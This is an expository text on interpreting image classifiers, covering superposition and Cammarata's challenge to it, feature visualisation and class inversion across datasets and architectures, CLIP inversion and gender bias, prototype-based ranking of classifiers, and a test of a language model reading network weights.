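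In this example, the first unit responds to both cats and cars only because space is limited. A search that maximises this unit will favour a cat, while a search along (0.7, 0.7) will favour a car. If networks work this way, researchers should visualise directions instead of units, but they first have to find those directions, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

The standard evidence for superposition in an image classifier comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. It describes a car feature in InceptionV1 whose signal appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer.

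### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that architectural problems made the later layers hard to read while weak visualisation tools made them look worse.

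*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao, 2026), a detailed Chinese report on the essay, describes the new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularisation so that the search followed the activation patterns of real images. They also looked for what lowers the neuron's activation most, not only what raises it. The neuron responded to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round shapes, such as balls and wheels, lowered its activation.

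Gao also offers a new explanation of the dog neurons, which is that they detect whether an object, such as a dog or a car, faces the camera and looks symmetrical. ImageNet has many more photographs of dogs than of cars, so searches that started from noise kept ending at images of dogs, and the neurons looked like dog detectors. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the supposed hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

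If this is right, the neuron looked mixed partly because of the method. A picture shows a whole object even when the neuron responds to only one property of it, and the search arrives at the object that is easiest to reach. Finding images with the lowest activation is also useful, since in this example the wheels help to rule out "car" as a description.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. Across a 300-fold range of model sizes, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind.

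To test what happens when a layer has too few neurons for its features, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so all information has to pass through the 10 neurons. Gao reports that all 10 were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of circle.

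This experiment is a good test of whether crowding always causes arbitrary mixtures, but the layer may be an easy case. Superposition is supposed to combine features that rarely occur together. Curves and rings appear in most photographs, often side by side, so storing them as overlapping directions would cause frequent errors. A similar experiment in a late layer, with features such as particular animals and vehicles, would be more informative.

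For the remaining odd combinations, Cammarata proposes what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its response step by step to related things. In Gao's example, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. Each step makes sense, though the first and last things have little in common. Cammarata retrained the original architecture and found that even its least readable neurons developed this way.

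The 99% figure depends on how broadly a neuron's one job may be described, as Cammarata acknowledges for similar estimates in language models. "V shapes" is a useful description only if it predicts the neuron's response to new images, including a cat's face with no obvious V in it. The figure also applies to a retrained network, so anyone who visualises the original InceptionV1, or an older network like it, still has to deal with messy late layers. The improved search is also not data-free, because it relies on activations from real images.

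### Replies to the essay

The essay drew both praise and scepticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also objects that the essay stretches the meaning of "readable". Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

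The follow-up studies concern language models, so they bear on image classifiers only indirectly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that most neurons in one model have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though it describes some as genuinely polysemantic. Using the paper's neuron descriptions, passages that a neuron responds to could be told apart from random ones with 95% accuracy. Labels for image neurons need the same kind of test.

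*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. It added "John" in both cases, meaning the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. An image unit could likewise respond to two kinds of object and have the same effect on later layers for both, and a picture of its inputs would not show this.

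Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation may have to include a great many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. InceptionV1 doesn't have one, but many newer image classifiers do. Even if the neurons in those networks were readable, features could still overlap in the stream.

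Images that seem unrelated may share a property that is easy to miss, such as a V shape or a frontal view. Under either explanation, a researcher should look for such a property and test it before deciding that the unit is mixed. If no shared property predicts the unit's response to new images, superposition becomes more plausible.

### Reading one class image

Suppose a researcher starts from noise and optimises an image's pixels for the class "catamaran" on a ResNet-50, using random shifts and a smoothness penalty. The result shows a pale triangular sail, two hulls and blue water, with soft outlines and no people. A second search, required to produce something different, gives a pale, pointed tent on grass, and the "catamaran" logit is similar. The example is invented, but its parts resemble those in published pictures.

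| In the pictures | What it suggests | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | A sail raises the logit | Cover the sail in photographs, then cover an equal area elsewhere | The logit falls more when the sail is covered |
| Two hulls | Little, since searches often repeat an object | Remove one hull from photographs of catamarans | The logit falls, so the second hull matters |
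| Water | Water raises the logit | Replace the water with sand, and in a control with water from another photograph | Only the sand lowers the logit |
| No people | Nothing about people | Add people to the decks in photographs | A stable logit would support invariance |
| Soft outlines | Probably the smoothness penalty | Repeat the search with a weaker penalty | The outlines become sharper |
| Tent | A second cue, or a shape shared with the sail | Show pale triangles on plain backgrounds, and tents with round tops | Only the triangles raise the logit, which favours the shared shape |

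The water test needs to measure the logits of more than one class. Suppose a photograph has logits of 12 for "catamaran", 11 for "yacht" and 5 for "barn", and replacing the water with sand changes them to 9, 8 and 5. Water then raises the catamaran logit by 3, as the visualisation suggested. But the lead over "yacht" is still 1, and if these two were the only classes, the probability of "catamaran" would be 73% with either background. Water helps the classifier to tell a catamaran from a barn but not from a yacht. To find what separates the two boats, the researcher could generate an image that maximises the difference between their logits, then test the features that appear in it.

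Repeating the measurements on many photographs would show whether the effect is typical. An auditor worried about spurious cues would also measure accuracy, since a fall of 3 in the logit matters most in photographs where another class scores nearly as high. If accuracy drops sharply for catamarans on beaches, the classifier depends on water in a way that could cause mistakes in use.

People could be missing from the image for several reasons, so their effect on the logit needs a separate test. The classifier may ignore them, they may raise the logit less than more sail would, or a person may be hard to form from noise during the search. If adding people to photographs raises the logit, the image left out a real cue. If adding people on deck leaves the logit unchanged, adding a crowd on a quay could still change it.

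The tent is the hardest part to interpret. If plain triangles raise the logit and round tents do not, the tent and the sail probably both reflect a triangular shape. If round tents raise it as much as pointed ones, triangular shape cannot fully explain the response, and pale cloth would be the next property to test.

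## What reconstructions show across datasets and architectures

The catamaran picture came from one search on one network. Comparing pictures across datasets or architectures is harder because the method often changes along with the network. Two pictures can show a difference between networks only if the same method made both and works about equally well on each network.

### Digits, clothing and small objects

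Reconstructions from classifiers trained on the smallest datasets mostly show an object with little around it, as do the training images. Each MNIST digit sits on a blank background, so a classifier has no scenery to learn. The eigenvectors of bilinear classifiers, which involve no image prior, mostly showed strokes for digits and edges for clothing.

For CIFAR-10, the choice of method matters more. Plain pixel searches usually produce noise, except on some adversarially trained classifiers. A poor CIFAR-10 picture may therefore reflect the search more than what the network has learned.

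Even when the search for a class prototype succeeds, the result can exaggerate the features of its class. *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data* compares class prototypes for a ResNet-18 with real training images, using the 512 features just before the logits. For one CIFAR-100 class, the features that the prototypes activated most were far more active in the prototypes than in the training images of that class. Five prototypes made from different random starts had more similar features when the network had been trained on the whole training set instead of a small part of it.

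### Backgrounds in ImageNet pictures

ImageNet photographs show objects in their usual surroundings, and these surroundings often appear in images generated from ImageNet classifiers. DeepInversion produced clouds around a balloon, and Prototype Generation put a face above an academic gown.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found a vision transformer unit whose synthetic image showed both grass and snow. The photograph that activated it most showed a wolf, but the unit responded only to the patches of grass and snow around the animal.

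A unit for grass and snow may not affect the final answer, so they also tested whole networks. They blacked out everything inside the rectangles that ImageNet provides to mark objects in some photographs. Eight networks still had the right class among their five highest scores for 16% to 34% of the images, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, so the surroundings carry information that the networks can use. But the photographs came from the training set, so the networks may have memorised some backgrounds, and the figures for new photographs could be lower.

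### Classes that differ only in small details

Datasets of bird species or flowers pose a different problem because their classes share most features. Suppose a classifier uses three features, a general bird shape, a red breast and a yellow breast, and weights them (10, 1, 0) for one species and (10, 0, 1) for another. The feature vectors of length 1 that maximise the two logits are about (0.995, 0.100, 0) and (0.995, 0, 0.100). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the two class images would show nearly the same bird.

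The classifier can still distinguish the species because the bird shape adds the same amount to both logits. Maximising the difference between the logits gives (0, 0.71, −0.71), which isolates the breast colours but removes the bird shape. The researcher has to choose between a picture people can recognise and one that shows what separates the classes.

The bird and flower pictures described earlier don't test this, because sparse inversion discards most of each image and adjoint inversion starts from a photograph of a particular bird. A study of cancer images provides better evidence, since some cancers look as similar as related species do.

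### Tissue images read by pathologists

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* examines two classifiers of microscope images of stained tissue. One distinguishes nine types of colorectal tissue, such as fat, muscle and tumour, and the other distinguishes eleven cancers from several organs. Both add one trained linear layer to UNI, a vision transformer pretrained on pathology images, and keep UNI's weights fixed. The classifiers therefore differ only in how they combine UNI's features into classes.

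The researchers described each image as a sum of waves, started from random values and maximised a class logit for 8,192 steps. They used logits because these gave the most coherent and recognisable pictures. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then labelled the synthetic images and real scans, and could say they were uncertain.

The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

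where P is how often two pathologists give an image the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. For the nine tissue types, κ was 0.75 for scans and 0.31 for synthetic images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, Pₑ would be 1/9, and these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 78% of the scans but only 39% of the synthetic images.

Some tissues remained recognisable. The image for fat had large empty bubbles with thin walls, and the one for lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) had densely packed small nuclei. The pathologists often confused muscle with the connective tissue around tumours. Both have long, thin cells and take up the same pink stain.

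The class images for the eleven cancers were harder to label. Those for adenocarcinomas of the colon, rectum, lung and prostate all showed similar glands, as expected from the bird example. Pathologists also confused less similar cancers, such as lymphoma and sarcoma. The classifier was right on 86% of real cancer images, so it must use differences that the class images either do not show or show in a form pathologists do not recognise.

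The researchers also made activation atlases, which require real images. They recorded UNI's activations for every training image at layer 14 of 24, arranged them on a map with similar activations close together, and divided the map into a grid. They then averaged the activations in each cell and used feature inversion to turn each average into a picture. Agreement was 0.58 on the tissue atlas. For cancers, it ranged from 0.11 on all eleven separately to 0.82 on a set of five, with colon and rectum cancer counted as one.

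They conclude that this ambiguity reflects real overlap between the cancers rather than flaws in the visualisation. This overlap may explain why agreement falls as the classes become more similar, since pathologists also agreed less on real scans of the cancers. It cannot explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, because both tests used the same nine tissue types. The better result for the atlas suggests that maximising a logit is partly responsible for that fall, although the comparison is not matched because the atlas pictures did not show each tissue equally often.

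The researchers describe the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations. They made the images from a single training run of each classifier and did not check whether other starting images or settings would give similar ones. Agreement among the four pathologists also does not show that they identified the tissue correctly.

### Shortcuts in the lowest frequencies

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on images of materials such as tissue, cloth and gravel relied mostly on the broadest patterns in the images, and became more accurate when those patterns were removed. These materials have no characteristic outline, so a classifier ought to recognise them by fine texture.

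Their method uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. They grouped the waves by frequency, removed some groups from both the training and test images, and trained a network from random weights each time. To find out which frequencies a trained network relied on, they removed one group at a time from the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

For tissue, textiles and ground surfaces, accuracy depended heavily on the lowest few groups. Removing those groups before training raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10 percentage points. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on colorectal tissue rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where objects have recognisable shapes, the gain was only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

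Much of this effect may come from colour and brightness. The lowest group contains only the average value of each colour channel. On ground surfaces, removing this group alone raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy over six training settings from 69.0% to 76.0%. Removing four groups gave the best result, which was only slightly higher at 76.8%.

The gains were larger on altered images. Adding fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by up to 70 points. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 points. Results on blurred images were mixed, because a network trained without low frequencies depends more on the fine detail that blurring destroys.

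Low frequencies are not always a shortcut in this sense. They were useful for classifying galaxies and satellite images, where removing them lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1 point. But relying on them made the networks less robust, since removing them raised accuracy on altered images by 3 to 7 points.

Şirin and colleagues illustrate the change by rebuilding real images from only the groups of waves that contributed most to accuracy. A textile photograph rebuilt for the ordinary network showed the background and broad shapes, while the version for the network trained without the 17 lowest groups showed fine detail. The CIFAR-10 images changed from smooth outlines to irregular structures.

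These pictures are not class inversions, and part of the contrast follows from how they were made. A network that never receives the lowest frequencies cannot use them, so they cannot appear in its picture. The gain in accuracy, rather than the pictures, shows that the fine detail was more useful.

Class inversion could easily miss this kind of shortcut. A smoothness penalty produces broad shapes whether or not the classifier relies on them, and ColorShift's random recolouring averages away the cue that seems to matter most for ground surfaces. An auditor who suspects such a shortcut would learn more by changing the average colour of real photographs.

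### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Before 2022, researchers had little success visualising the inner units of vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues started from noise and used a total-variation penalty, random shifts, ColorShift and added noise that faded over 400 steps. This gave clear pictures for the feed-forward layers but mostly high-frequency patterns for the keys, queries and values, the numbers that the attention layers use to pass information between patches.

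One suggested explanation for why single keys and queries are hard to visualise is that attention layers pack too many features into too few numbers, with 768 per patch compared with 3,072 inside a feed-forward layer. A simpler explanation may be that attention depends on the inner product of a query and a key, which stays the same if both rotate together. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) have an inner product of 5, and so do (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), the same vectors after a quarter turn. The rotation changes the individual numbers without changing the network's behaviour. In a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives single units a more definite role.

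In the feed-forward layers, the pictures progressed from edges and textures to parts and whole objects, as they do in convolutional networks. The transformers' pictures had better backgrounds than the convolutional networks' did, which prompted the test with masked photographs. The table gives the normalised top-5 accuracy of four of the eight networks.

| Network | Whole photograph | Object only | Background only |
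|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The transformers did better whether the foreground or the background was missing, so they make more use of the background but don't depend on it more. This difference lies in the networks, because the test used no synthetic images. The architecture may not be the only cause, since the training procedures also differed. Size seems a less likely cause, as the much larger ResNet-152 did only slightly better than ResNet-50.

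Tests on photographs also show that architectures differ in their use of fine detail. Removing high frequencies from ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of ResNets far more than that of transformers. In the texture study, removing low frequencies helped in ten of twelve combinations of network and dataset, and the two exceptions were transformers trained on textiles. Şirin and colleagues attribute these exceptions to transformers' stronger preference for low frequencies, combined with textile photographs that contain whole people and backgrounds as well as fabric.

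Comparisons based only on how synthetic images look are less conclusive. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applied the same Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16, using 1,000 steps for each. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet repeated the insects across the picture, ResNet50V2 produced sharply separated forms, and the transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries.

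The paper attributes the diffuse images to attention, which combines information from the whole image. But ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, compared with 4.2 million in MobileNet, and the paper notes that large transformers are harder to optimise. The search may have made less progress on ViT-B/16 in the same number of steps. Comparing each picture's activations with those of photographs would help to show whether the diffuse images come from different features or a failed search.

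Transformers and convolutional networks appear more similar when their features are studied through real images instead of synthesised ones. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people interpreted features from three transformers by looking at the images and patches that activated them most. Many were familiar from convolutional networks, including edges, curves and simple textures. One feature in the fifth layer responded to the foreheads of various animals, so a network can evidently have quite specific features even when its class images look vague.

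### One architecture, five training aims

Keeping the architecture fixed removes some of these problems. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, applied the visualisation method of Ghiasi and colleagues to randomly chosen units in five transformers of the same basic design, ViT-B. The models had learned to do different things:

| Model | Training aim or data | Pictures from late layers |
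|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K model | Labelled photographs | Specific textures |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | Specific textures |
| SAM | Divide images into regions | Specific textures |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | Recognisable things |
| DINOv2 | General-purpose image features | Complex abstract shapes |

All five models showed similar simple patterns in their early layers and differed in the middle and late layers. In a separate test with linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations, the best model and layer depended on the task. The models therefore contain different information, although they differed in their training data as well as in what they were trained to do. The pictures alone could not have established this, because one set of weights may be easier to optimise through than another even when the architecture is the same.

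Individual units also differ between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. In a CLIP transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit whose synthetic image resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it included bloody weapons and zombies, which look little alike but are all associated with death. Another unit responded to views from above. The researchers did not see such features in transformers trained only as image classifiers.

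For a third CLIP unit, the synthetic image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs also showed many copies of other objects. The unit seemed to respond to repetition. The synthetic image was misleading on its own because it could show repetition only by repeating a particular thing, in this case people.

### Inverting models trained with captions

CLIP can be inverted using any phrase, so the resulting images can reveal associations that a fixed list of classes would miss. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* optimises the pixels of an image while enlarging it in stages from 64 to 224 pixels across. The method combined concepts well, producing a panda mixing chemicals, for example, but was less good at showing relations between them. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a large kitten chasing a small dog, probably because CLIP treats a sentence largely as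 a collection of words.

The researchers also looked for gender bias by generating 100 images per neutral prompt and using a different CLIP model to classify each as a man or a woman. That model classified 98 of the images for a successful student as men, all 100 for a nurse as women, and 99 for a firefighter as men.

The student result may reflect a general tendency to depict an unspecified person as a man, rather than an association between success and men. That tendency would also explain why the search produced men in 96 of 100 images for a person with a high-paying job, 97 for a person with a low-paying job and 96 for a criminal. It cannot explain the nurse result, which is better evidence that CLIP links gender with a particular profession.

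The percentages also exaggerate the strength of a bias, because they show which version CLIP scores higher but not by how much. If images of male students scored 0.31 for a prompt and images of female students 0.30, a perfect search would produce a man every time. The second CLIP model may also share the biases of the first.

Comparing three models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different training data is more informative. The researchers used the names of nine celebrities as prompts and counted how many images a safety filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

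| Training data | Images of five women flagged | Images of four men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |

The architecture, search and filter were the same for every row, so the large differences between rows most likely come from the training data, though the training procedures may have differed too. All three models produced more flagged images for women, which suggests a bias common to large collections of web images.

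The researchers also compared CLIP models that used a ResNet-50 image network but were trained on different amounts of data. Those trained on 12 or 15 million captioned images produced much poorer pictures than the one trained on 400 million. A model trained on less data may have learned fewer visual concepts, or its gradients may be harder to follow, and we can't tell from the pictures which explanation is right. The researchers also acknowledge that associations found by inversion may not affect CLIP in its normal uses.

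### Ranking classifiers by their prototypes

If better networks have more distinct class prototypes, a researcher could compare classifiers without any test images. *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data* proposes a score based on this idea:

1. Make a prototype for each of the K classes by class inversion.
2. Record the network's features for each prototype, just before the logits.
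3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of feature vectors, including each vector with itself.
4. Subtract the average of these K² similarities from 1.

A high score means that the prototypes activate different features. To test the score, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 on each of three datasets in seven stages, starting with a quarter of the training images and adding more at each stage. The correlation between the score and test accuracy over the seven stages was 0.97 for both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and 0.99 for CIFAR-10.

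Accuracy rose at every stage, so any quantity that also rose steadily would correlate with it. For example, the share of training images used so far correlates with accuracy at 0.99 or more on all three datasets, at least as well as the score does. The test shows that the score improves as one network improves, but not that it can rank networks trained independently, which is what a user choosing between two downloaded classifiers would need it to do.

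The score also cannot be compared reliably across datasets. The final Tiny ImageNet network scored 0.845 with 53.1% accuracy, while the final CIFAR-10 network scored 0.829 with 94.0% accuracy. This is partly because the score includes each vector's similarity with itself, which is always 1 and lowers the score more when there are few classes. Removing these self-comparisons raises the CIFAR-10 score to 0.92 and leaves the Tiny ImageNet score at 0.85, but CIFAR-100 would then score only 0.82, below Tiny ImageNet despite its higher accuracy of 72.3%.

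The paper suggests that a well-trained network should score at least 0.8. By that rule, a CIFAR-10 network with 88.5% accuracy would fail with a score of 0.794, and a Tiny ImageNet network with 50.9% accuracy would pass with 0.816.

A second score measures how far each prototype's features are from those of the nearest adversarial example. It correlated less well with accuracy, at 0.97 for CIFAR-100, 0.91 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.82 for CIFAR-10. The researchers hoped it would measure robustness but had not yet tested it on adversarially trained networks.

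### Naming a dataset from its weights

A language model can also read a classifier's weights as text, without making any pictures. A November 2026 report by Takehi and others described GPT-6 Astra doing this to identify what small networks had learned. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested a similar ability in Claude Opus 5.5, using convolutional classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received every weight and batch-norm statistic, rounded to three decimal places, but no class names. It could not run code or the classifier.

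The table shows its answers when asked to name the training dataset, with the confidence it stated.

| Actual dataset | Answers |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 both times (90% and 92%) |
| Photographs of fast food | CIFAR-10 all three times (45%, 50% and 60%) |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | The right dataset once (35%), CIFAKE once (30%) |
| KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters | MNIST both times (80% and 85%) |

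Three of the nine answers were right. This is hardly better than always answering "CIFAR-10", which would have been right twice. Even when it answered wrongly for KMNIST, the model correctly identified the images as greyscale, with sparse strokes on a dark background.

Two altered copies of a CIFAR-10 network help to explain the correct answers. In one, Ahmed changed the order of the outputs without affecting what the network computed. The model correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs together but named them using CIFAR-10's standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In the other copy, shuffling the weights within each layer reduced the classifier's accuracy to 7.8%. The model still guessed CIFAR-10, but with only 45% confidence.

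A revised question required a description of the images and classes but made the dataset's name optional. The model named all ten classes correctly for two CIFAR-10 networks, but reciting the dataset's standard class order would have given the same answers. It described a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy as an animal classifier and got none of the six classes right. It correctly identified that a feature sensitive to dark green favoured one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when the class was trees.

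The model was better at simple calculations. It inferred, partly from the batch-norm statistics, that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. Under the usual update rule, the running variance of a channel with almost no variation would fall from 1 to about 0.9³ = 0.729 in three steps.

Most of these results come from a single run with one language model, and it may be unrealistic to expect any reader to follow 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator. Ahmed proposes repeating the test with Python available, so that the model could run the classifier or carry out class inversion itself instead of guessing what the dark green feature responds to.
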